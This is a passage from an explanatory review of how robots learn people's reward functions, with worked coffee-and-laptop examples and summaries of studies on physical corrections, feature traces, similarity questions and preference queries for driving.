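After the second push, path B has the higher reward and the robot switches to it. Because the robot has changed its reward and not just its path, it will also steer around a second laptop further along the desk.

Because of this approximation, identical pushes always shift the weights by the same amount, and learning stops when the person is satisfied and lets go. In the maximum entropy method, by contrast, the updates shrink to zero as the predictions approach the demonstrations. The person in the example has a true weight of −2 on closeness, but they stop pushing when the robot's weight reaches −0.6, because that is enough to avoid the laptop on this desk. On a desk where the detour is longer, the robot might go over the laptop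 again. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when to carry the learned weights over to new tasks.

The other simplifications seem to hurt performance only slightly, at least in a toy problem. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the fast rule with a slower method that keeps a full set of probabilities. A simulated person wanted a cup carried lower, and the weight could take only two values. The fast rule had a regret of 0.62 and the slower method 0.55 (lower is better). They also simulated a robot that bent its path after each push but learned nothing, and it needed more corrections to avoid a laptop than the learning robot, which needed four.

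### Ten people and three tasks

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A JACO2 arm with seven joints carried a cup in three tasks. A wrong reward made it tilt the cup in the first task, carry the cup too high above the table in the second, and pass over a laptop in the third. The reward had two features, one for the arm's velocity and one for the aspect that needed correcting. Because a person's true weights can't be observed directly, the researchers chose the correct behaviour themselves. They showed it to the participants and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone.

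The researchers measured the total force people applied, the time they spent pushing during the 15-second task, and how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value. Learning improved all three (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Survey topic | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
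| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The learning helped people, but they couldn't see what the robot had learned.

Each task had only one unknown weight, which made the test easier because the robot could not mistake which feature a push was meant to correct.

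### One feature at a time

When several weights are unknown, a push can change weights the person did not mean to change. In the coffee example, each push away from the laptop also made the path longer, so the rule moved the weight on length from −1.0 to −0.8, as if the person minded long paths less. Somebody who pushes a seven-jointed arm towards the table can easily tilt the cup as well, and the robot then learns to tilt cups. Real users do not give corrections that isolate what they want to change, according to the abstract reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. For this reason, Bajcsy and colleagues changed the rule in 2018 to assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time.

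Losey and colleagues derive it as follows. If only the weight of feature i changed, the robot's best plan would change too, and its feature totals would move in some direction Jᵢ. A push that was meant for feature i should move the totals in roughly the same direction. The probability of the observed change ΔΦ is therefore

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a task, so the method assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. This requires features on comparable scales, since otherwise the choice of units would determine which one changed most. In the coffee example, a push changes closeness by 0.3 and length by 0.1, so only the weight on closeness changes. After two pushes the weights are −1.0 and −0.6, and path B scores slightly higher, at −1.46 to −1.48.

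Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body by accident. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The rules did equally well with a simulated person who pushed perfectly.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, the robot learned a significantly more accurate reward with the one-at-a-time rule. When only the height was wrong, that rule protected the cup's angle better, but the robot learned the height less well than with the original rule. This is probably because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot learned nothing about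 height from them. In both tasks the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt that they had less to undo, but they didn't push for less time or with less force.

Both rules also treat every push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) points out that people often need to make several connected corrections in an intricate task, and that a robot loses information if it learns from each one independently.

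### When no known feature explains the push

Whichever rule it follows, the robot attributes each push to features on its list. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a woman who pushes a robot's arm to move it further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. The push also moves the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

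Their remedy is to estimate β and treat it as the robot's confidence that it understands the person. The idea came from work on predicting pedestrians, in which a robot trusts its forecasts less when people walk in ways its model considers unlikely. The two coffee paths show why it can work. For a robot that scores only length, with a weight of −1, a person who picks the longer path B does something with likelihood

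P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4β))

This is greatest at β = 0, so that value fitted best earlier. For a robot that also has the closeness feature with the correct weight, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which grows with β. Suppose each robot starts with three equally likely values of β, and the person picks B three times.

| β | Length only: chance of B | Length only: belief after three choices | Both features: chance of B | Both features: belief after three choices |
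|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The same three choices give one robot low confidence in its understanding and the other high confidence. But the example works only because the weight on length is fixed. If that weight can turn positive, the robot can again misread the choices as a preference for long paths, and a high β will fit them again.

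Estimating β and the weights together, as in the general method that Bobu and colleagues set out in 2020, is too slow while somebody is pushing an arm. The 2018 method therefore estimates β first, from the effort of the push. It takes the change in features that the push produced and calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

β = k / (2 · (‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

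where u_H is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, and k is the number of joints. When the woman pushes the arm away from her body, it may also sink a little towards the table. A light push straight down would have lowered it just as much. If her push has a squared effort of 10 and the light one has 1, β is only 0.39, and the robot has good reason to think that height was not the point. If she had pushed almost straight down, so that the smallest equivalent effort was 9.5, β would have been 7.

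Bobu and colleagues then collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of β came from features the robot had and which from features it lacked. From these records, the robot calculates how likely a new push is to concern something it can measure. It uses the result to scale the update:

θ_new = θ_old + α · w · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The factor w lies between 0 and 1. When the push almost certainly concerns a known feature, w is close to 1 and the update is nearly the same as the 2017 rule. When the push almost certainly concerns something else, w is close to 0 and the weights hardly change.

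In a test of the estimate, 12 people pushed an arm once per run to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. β, computed afterwards for robots with different subsets of these features, was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the features it had, so a robot that learns from every push would have learned something wrong.

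Twelve people then corrected a learning arm in four tasks. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and in each pair the robot had the feature it needed for only one task. The cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always learned fully when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two did not differ significantly when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. They did not find it better at completing the task or at understanding them, which makes sense because it had only avoided learning the wrong thing.

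The robot can't tell from low confidence which feature is missing, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that a single correction contains enough information to identify it. Somebody has to teach the robot the feature separately. Low confidence can also come from a clumsy push, in which case the robot ignores a valid correction. High confidence can be wrong too. A person might push the arm straight down to keep the cup away from a lamp overhead. This is also the most efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so a robot with no feature for the lamp would confidently learn to keep the cup closer to the table.

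### When people choose to step in

These methods learn from how a push changes the path, but they ignore when the person pushes. Someone who watches an arm for ten seconds before pushing it probably found most of its motion during that time acceptable.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this timing in 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each participant spent an hour supervising an arm that put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed planned paths, some of which aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour.

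They first trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion. These included how directly the arm was heading for the hole, how steadily it moved, how early its motion revealed its destination and how efficient its path was. For comparison, they trained the same network on efficiency alone, which represents the usual Boltzmann assumption that people step in when the robot's behaviour becomes less optimal. Over 200 random divisions of the data, the network with all seven measures consistently predicted corrections better and came significantly closer to the true number of them. No single measure explained the advantage. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, which suggests that people watch how the arm moves more than how far it has to go.

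The second test was to infer which hole the person had in mind at the moment they grabbed the arm. Wang and colleagues combined two sources of evidence:

P(goal | when, where) ∝ P(when | goal)^0.8 · P(where | goal)^0.2

"Where" covers the position of the grip and the direction and speed of the first movement. For corrections in the first 90% of the planned path, combining "where" with timing estimated the goal significantly more accurately than either alone. When corrections from the last 10% were included, position alone did better, because by then the arm was usually close to the hole. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, since people tended to release the arm very near the goal.

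Most people waited a long time to correct the robot. Only 876 corrections, roughly a quarter of the total, came in the first 90% of the path. Timing helps with these corrections, which are also the ones that leave the robot some time to act on what it has inferred.

### Turning a correction into comparisons

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used those 876 corrections to learn a value function, which here scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. They turned each correction into pairs of behaviours, one of which the person presumably preferred, without assuming that the corrected path was ideal.

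Some pairs come from after the intervention, where the corrected path should be better than the rest of the robot's plan. Wang and Fitzgerald compared the two paths either whole or at 30 matched moments. Other pairs come from before the intervention. One version assumes that the value falls steadily until the person steps in, and another assumes that it rises to a peak and then falls. The learned values had to work both for inferring the goal and for predicting how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

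| Source of the comparisons | Error in the inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: 30 matched moments | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady fall | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then fall | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Behaviour after the intervention was more informative about the goal, while behaviour before it was better for predicting the next intervention. Bajcsy and colleagues compared the same pair of whole paths in 2017, and splitting that comparison into moments cut the goal error by about nine-tenths. These results come from a small neural network. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced it with a weighted sum of features, as used in the earlier work on pushes, the best goal error rose from 0.073 to 1.574, so the simpler reward fitted these corrections badly.

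They also combined the matched moments with the steady fall, keeping a separate value function for each. The combination beat an adapted version of MILE on both tests (p < 0.001). MILE is a 2025 method that also learns from the timing and content of interventions. The combination performed well on both tests, but did not significantly beat the better of its two parts on either. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not trained on.

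Training used the true goal of each correction, which the researchers knew because they had set the task. A household robot would rarely have that information. Wang and Fitzgerald have also not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a well-timed push, like repeated detours, can't show whether the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop or from a wooden bowl next to it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person change the arm's surroundings instead of pushing it. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the improvement. In the coffee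 example, the robot would repeat path A while the person slid the laptop out of the way.

| Change in feature | Person pushes the arm | Person moves the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | +0.1 | 0 |
| Closeness to the laptop | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Closeness to the bowl | −0.3 | 0 |

The edit has one possible explanation instead of the push's three. An edit can also express preferences that no movement of the arm can. Ngui and colleagues use an extended-reality system with a virtual robot and virtual objects, in which a person can swap an empty cup for a full one to show that the contents matter.

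FERRET learns a feature from a series of arm positions or scene edits that runs from bad to good. Experiments compared two designs of FERRET with FERL, an earlier method for teaching a robot a missing feature by guiding its arm. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". Moving a laptop to the left then changes the model's input in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from either. The graph model receives the positions of the hand, the objects and their corners, and has to learn the important relations itself.

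Ngui and colleagues compared the methods in three scenes, with five training runs for each number of examples. When the laptop stood alone, every method learned from arm movements to avoid it, but only the relational model learned a consistent feature from both arm movements and edits. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, no method identified from arm movements which object mattered. From edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. The graph models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop. In the third scene, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it treated open and closed cups alike. The graph models did best, with almost no error for the closed cup.

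The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet studied whether other people would choose to edit a scene when they could push the arm instead. The purpose of each edit is also clear in FERRET, because the person makes it while the robot replays its motion. But in an ordinary home people move laptops for many other reasons, and a robot that learned from every such move would repeat the mistake of learning from every push.

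## Teaching features the robot lacks: traced motions and similarity questions

When no known feature explains a person's push, a robot can infer that it probably lacks a feature, but not which one. If it asked for demonstrations and trained a neural network on raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, the network would have to learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time. A few demonstrations are rarely enough for that. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents FERL, a method in which the person first teaches the missing feature by itself and the robot then learns its weight.

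### Guiding the arm from strong to weak

To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where closeness is highest, and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The recorded sequence of states is called a feature trace, and FERL assumes that the feature's value decreases from start to finish. The person doesn't have to give numerical values for the feature. Bobu and Peng point out that people give such values imprecisely, and that a network would need so many that providing them would be a burden.

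Every pair of states in a trace becomes a training comparison. Suppose a short trace has four states with closeness 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot doesn't know these values, but it knows their order, which gives it six comparisons: 0.8 against each of the other three, 0.5 against the two below it, and 0.3 against 0.1. A trace of m states yields m(m − 1)/2. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended version of the work, give the average length of a trace as 31 states, which makes 465 comparisons. (The 2020 paper gives 39 for the same experiment, which would make 741.)

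A small neural network turns a state into a number, the feature's value. FERL applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these values instead of to rewards, which gives P(s above s′), the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. Training makes the observed orderings as probable as possible. This fixes the order within each trace, but one trace could still run from 5 down to 4 and another from 2 down to 1. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, and treats every pair of starting states and every pair of final states as a tie. The full loss is

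loss = −Σ log P(s above s′) − λ · Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

where the first sum covers the ordered pairs and the second covers the ties. A tie contributes least when both of its probabilities are 0.5, which means the two states have equal values. The number λ sets how much the ties count. If a trace has to start or stop partway, the person can say so with a percentage.

Ten traces, each with 31 states, give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 ties. Many of the pairs are nearly redundant, since neighbouring states differ very little and the person made only ten movements. But the traces cover places that a good demonstration would avoid, such as the space right above the laptop.

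The robot then adds the trained network to its list of features with a weight of zero. It returns to the push it couldn't explain and applies the one-feature-at-a-time rule, which here changes only the new feature's weight. Without the push, the robot could measure closeness but couldn't tell whether the person wants more or less of it. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feature traces as a purely supplementary kind of feedback.

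### How good were the traced features?

An expert who knew the algorithm taught a JACO arm six features, including height above the table, the angle of a coffee cup, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

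Errors generally shrank with more traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalised the arm for being above either of two objects or, less heavily, between them, and ten traces captured only its general shape. The raw state contained 27 numbers for positions, and also the rotation of the robot's hand. The network struggled to learn from both together because of spurious correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only the positions or only the rotation, depending on the feature. A person therefore still had to choose the relevant measurements.

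The researchers then tested whether the features led to better rewards. The baseline was a maximum entropy method that trained a neural network on raw states from demonstrations. In one set of tasks, the robot already had one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, the cup's angle, but lacked a second relevant feature. In another set, it started with no features and had to learn a reward that depended on one, two or three features. In this second set, the baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, while FERL received up to 10 traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations. A demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace.

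Twelve people who had never used FERL also taught three of the features, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. They did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), though with 12 people this is weak evidence that the two were equally good. Several participants knew which motions they wanted to show but found the mouse frustrating.

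| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | FERL's reward compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, on the real arm | More accurate with any amount of data |
| One missing feature | Novices, in simulation | More accurate |
| All features from scratch | Expert, on the real arm | More accurate overall, but the baseline caught up when only the table mattered |
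| All features from scratch | Novices, in simulation | No significant difference |

A rough feature was still useful alongside an accurate one that the robot already had, but the advantage disappeared when every feature was rough. The test put FERL at a disadvantage, because the baseline still used expert demonstrations from the real arm while FERL had to use what novices had drawn with a mouse. Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do better with a real arm, which seems likely, but they did not test it. They also told the participants which features to teach, whereas someone at home would have to work out what the robot was missing.

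### Which two are most alike?

To trace a feature, a person must identify it and find a path along which it steadily weakens. This is difficult for something as vague as comfort, and awkward for a strict limit that the arm either crosses or doesn't. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) requires much less of the person, who picks the two most similar of three trajectories shown by the robot. Two trajectories should seem alike if they match on everything the person cares about, even if the arm moves quite differently in each.

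SIRL trains a neural network to turn each trajectory into an embedding, here a list of six numbers. Matching trajectories should end up close together and the odd one out further away. The triplet loss measures how far the network is from this:

L(a, p, n) = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

Here a and p are the two trajectories the person matched, n is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero when d(a, n) exceeds d(a, p) by at least α. Since a and p are interchangeable, SIRL adds the same loss with the two swapped.

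Suppose the robot carries coffee to the left of a laptop in one trajectory, to the right of it in another and straight over it in the third. The person picks the left and right trajectories as the similar pair because neither risks spilling coffee on the laptop. For simplicity, let the embedding be a single number and α be 0.2.

| Trajectory | Embedding based on position | Embedding based on closeness |
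|---|---|---|
| Left of the laptop | 0 | 0.1 |
| Over the laptop | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right of the laptop | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total loss | 1.90 | 0 |

The position-based embedding places the left and right paths furthest apart, and each contributes 1 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95 to the loss. Training moves the network towards something like the last column.

The robot can't tell from the person's answer whether they want the cup near the laptop or far from it, so the same embedding works for people who want opposite things. Someone with a full mug wants it kept away from the laptop, while someone with a single espresso may prefer it close, to leave the rest of the table clear. The robot trains a separate reward network for each person on top of the shared embedding, using ordinary choices between two trajectories.

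### A hundred answers or a thousand

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL's embedding with four others. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input. SinglePref learned from the preferences of one simulated person who weighted every feature equally, and MultiPref learned from those of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards. The fourth embedding came from an untrained network with random weights. SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref all received the same number of answers.

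They ran the comparison in a small grid world and on a simulated JACO arm, where each trajectory contained 2,037 numbers. Four features mattered in each environment. They measured how well a linear formula could recover those features from the embedding, and how well rewards built on the embedding predicted the choices of 20 new simulated people.

In the grid world, SIRL beat every baseline, and 100 answers to similarity questions gave about the same reward accuracy as 1,000. On the arm, with 100 answers, rewards built on SIRL's embedding did no better than those built on the random network. SIRL began to overtake the baselines as the number of answers grew, and with 1,000 it beat them all.

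The random network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Training on preferences for one task can teach a network spurious correlations that later reward learning has to undo. Spreading the same number of answers over more people didn't solve this. In the grid world, MultiPref with 50 people was worse than the random network at recovering the true features, probably because each person gave so few answers.

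Ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each about a simulated arm. Only its distances from the table and the laptop mattered. The researchers pooled the answers into one embedding and gave each person a preference to express, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen. The embedding was twice as good as a random one for predicting the two features (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned with it also predicted people's choices better (p = 0.025), including when the person's own similarity answers were left out of training (p = 0.043).

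The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged the same paths differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled when two paths matched on height but not on distance from the laptop. A person then has to decide which feature matters more, so the answer may contain some of the preference that SIRL is supposed to leave out. Bobu and colleagues also admit that, by explaining the two features beforehand, they had almost "engineered" the representation they wanted to measure.

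### What each method asks of a person

Tracing a motion takes more skill than answering a similarity question, because the person must know the feature, handle the arm and cover enough different directions and heights. About ten traces give the robot a named feature that it can reuse and people can inspect. Answering a similarity question only requires looking and clicking, but each answer yields one triplet, while a trace yields hundreds of ordered pairs. Similarity questions also produce six unlabelled numbers, which makes it harder to see what the robot has learned or to correct it.

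SIRL is better when many people share a robot design. A manufacturer could collect the thousand answers from a crowd, and each new owner would only have to teach their own preferences. FERL suits a person who has just pushed a robot's arm and knows why they did it. Typing the name of a feature would be quicker, and the 2026 work from MIT and New York University lets people do that. The SIRL experiments did not include FERL, so the evidence doesn't show which method learns more from the same amount of a person's time.

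### Learning from what people choose to try

Both methods give people extra work before the robot does anything for them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) avoids this by using data that people already produce when they customise a robot. For example, someone browsing a menu of robot sounds plays the ones that seem promising and skips the rest. The paper's method, CLEA, treats these choices as answers to similarity questions.

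Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. They chose head movements, sounds and videos for its screen to show, for instance, that it was searching or had found something. They could answer questions that offered three options at a time, or browse up to a hundred options and try any on the robot. On average, each person tried about 73 behaviours while browsing and answered 15 questions. Trying a behaviour took about 9 seconds and answering a question took 27.

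CLEA forms triplets from two behaviours the person tried and one they skipped, or the reverse, and trains on the same loss as SIRL. These triplets are a noisier signal of similarity than deliberate answers, because two skipped sounds may have nothing in common except that nobody played them, and people tried some behaviours just to find out what the robot could do. CLEA relies on this noise averaging out over many people.

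Dennler and colleagues tested the learned features using behaviour rankings from another 42 people. They trained linear rewards on embeddings of five sizes for each of the three kinds of signal, and measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the direction of each person's favourite. The best embedding was trained with CLEA in 13 of the 15 combinations of size and signal. CLEA alone was best in only one of these. In the other 12, the best embedding also used an autoencoder's loss, and no single version was best throughout. The highest score was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even the best embeddings left much of people's taste unexplained.

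With neural network rewards, a version of CLEA predicted choices best for videos and sounds, but a random network did equally well for head movements. The method also needs behaviours that people can judge from a quick preview. A picture can represent a video quite well, but an arm carrying a cup past a laptop is harder to preview. Owners who already know what their robot can do may explore less, which would give CLEA less to learn from.

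### When a feature stops mattering

A robot can learn a feature correctly and still give it too much weight. When a robot carries a cup past a laptop, its closeness to the laptop matters if the cup is full but hardly matters if it is empty. A robot with one fixed weight on closeness will take an unnecessary detour around the laptop with an empty cup, while a robot that learns a new reward for each situation will need new feedback every time.

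*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the feature. A calibrated feature is a small network that computes a new value from the original feature and the full state. In the coffee example, it could leave closeness unchanged for a full cup and reduce it to zero for an empty one, while the weights stay at −1 on length and −2 on closeness.

| Cup | Calibrated closeness, path A | Calibrated closeness, path B | Reward of A | Reward of B |
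|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

The robot goes around the laptop with a full cup and straight over it with an empty one.

To teach this, the person compares two states and says in which the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. For distance from the laptop, an empty cup nearby is better than a full one. For distance from a stove, any two positions are equivalent while the stove is off. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the answers into a training loss, with extra weight on the ties. The robot then learns its reward, a weighted sum of the calibrated features, from ordinary comparisons.

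In three simulated tasks, an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil while the stove's heat and the object's weight, fullness or sharpness varied. The baselines learned a shared representation from the preferences of 1 to 50 simulated people. When only one feature depended on the situation, calibrated features gave rewards up to 15% more accurate than the baselines' after 5 to 10 comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assumed a person would know which feature this was, so they asked all 100 teaching questions about it, while the baselines had to identify it from preferences. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation and the questions had to cover all of them.

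The method also had trouble with its motivating example. The simulated training states were random, so few showed a stove completely off or a cup completely empty, and the calibrated features failed to learn that distance does not matter in those cases. The problem did not appear in a study with 12 people, where heat and sharpness took only a few fixed levels. Participants rated features trained on 25 of their answers as significantly closer to their preferences than the original features. The ratings rose again with 50 answers and then levelled off.

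People also disagreed about the effect of the situation. Six of the twelve shared a general view of how a utensil's sharpness should change its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations. A manufacturer could supply a common starting point, but many owners would still have to adjust it. They could adjust only features whose meaning they understood, which rules out the unlabelled numbers of a SIRL embedding.

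### Choosing what to show next

Once it has an embedding, the robot still has to choose which behaviours to show a person while it learns their reward. A common approach is to choose the ones whose ranking would give the robot the most information. These tend to be behaviours that its current estimate scores equally. As the estimate improves, they become nearly equal under the true reward as well, and none is especially good. The person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and can't tell that the robot is learning.

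CMA-ES, a search method inspired by evolution, instead samples new behaviours around its current best guess, then moves that guess towards the ones the person ranks highly. The behaviours improve, but they can be so similar that people can't tell them apart. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG. This method samples many behaviours around the current guess, sorts them into one group for each option the person will rank, and shows the centre of each group, so the options are both promising and distinct.

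They simulated 100 people who each completed 30 rankings of four behaviours. The table gives the average alignment (1 is perfect) between the learned and true weights during the process.

| Numbers in the embedding | Most informative behaviours | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

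CMA-ES-IG learned the weights best only in the larger embeddings, but the behaviours it showed were better on average at every size. With embeddings of 32 numbers, it took 5 milliseconds, while the search for the most informative behaviours took 6 seconds. Dennler and colleagues concluded that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods in four further simulations with small embeddings, including driving and the design of a robot's voice. But their averages for the voice task show a larger gap of 0.051, with an alignment of 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.852 for the best other method.

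Fourteen people then taught a JACO arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a tabletop robot called Blossom how to look happy, sad or angry. They rated CMA-ES-IG as more responsive to their input than either alternative, and as easier to use than plain CMA-ES. They liked it best overall and liked the search for the most informative behaviours least. The embeddings in this study had only four and six numbers, and in simulation the search for informative behaviours had learned the weights most accurately at about that size. The study measured people's opinions but not what the robots had learned about them, so the method people liked best may not have learned their preferences most accurately.

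## Comparisons: simulated driving, exoskeletons and table setting

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive. Demonstrations suit this badly because they show how people drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. People also find it hard to score a manoeuvre from 1 to 10. Picking the better of two simulated drives is much easier, but each choice provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that picks its questions carelessly will need a great many answers.

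### Choosing which drives to compare

The two drives in each question differ only in how the person's own car behaves. The road, the starting positions and the other car's moves are the same. The reward is a weighted sum of five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading along the road, and distance from the other car.

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains the method in full. The robot assigns probabilities to many sets of weights instead of settling on one. It starts with every set in a ball around zero equally likely, and after each answer it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and the Bradley-Terry formula.

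Before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, their total has shrunk, and Sadigh calls the lost part the volume removed. The robot can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it looks for the question whose less productive answer still removes the most:

volume removed = min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

Here P(A | w) is the chance that a person with weights w picks drive A, and E is the average over the robot's current beliefs about w. The robot estimates this average from a sample of possible weights. It can then calculate how a small change to the steering or the starting positions would alter the result, and build a new question step by step instead of picking one from a list.

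The robot plans only one question ahead, but Sadigh proved that with about three times as many questions as the best possible plan, it removes 95% of the volume that plan would remove, apart from errors in sampling and optimisation.

In the first test, simulated people with known weights answered the questions. Sadigh measured the average alignment between the robot's beliefs and the true weights. The method did significantly better than comparing the best drives for two randomly drawn sets of weights or picking the best question from a fixed set (p < 0.0001 for both). Its advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the algorithms could choose any difference in features without having to find two real drives that produced it. Building questions from scratch therefore helps mainly because possible drives are too varied for a fixed set to cover well.

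Real people then answered ten questions each, starting from a reference set of weights. They rated drives based on their learned weights above drives based on altered weights. However, most ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car, since everyone may have liked the same sensible driving. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the limited features and the simulator.

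In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tested the first of these explanations on a driving scenario from earlier work. They kept the hand-written features and trained a neural network on the comparisons to learn one more. The expanded reward predicted choices better and differed for each user. Comparisons can thus help fill a gap in the feature list, although someone has to work out afterwards what the new feature measures.

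### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that removing the most volume is the wrong goal, by proving that a question offering two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing.

The coffee example shows why. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person's weight on closeness to the laptop being 0 or −2, and assumes that their weight on path length is −1 and that they are fairly reliable (β = 5). It can ask them to compare path A, which goes over the laptop, with path B, which goes around it, or it can show them path A twice.

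| Question | Chance of the second option if the weight is 0 | Chance if the weight is −2 | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A or B | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.70 bits |

Showing path A twice removes half of the volume whatever the person answers, but it removes the same share from both guesses, so the robot's beliefs don't change. It still scores higher than the useful question. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the search usually got stuck on a lower-scoring question before it found the useless one with the highest score.

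Even when the two options differ, they can be too similar to tell apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast it should move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. In theory the answer rules out half of the range, but people can't see the difference between those two speeds.

Their replacement is information gain, which is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It is equal to

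information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

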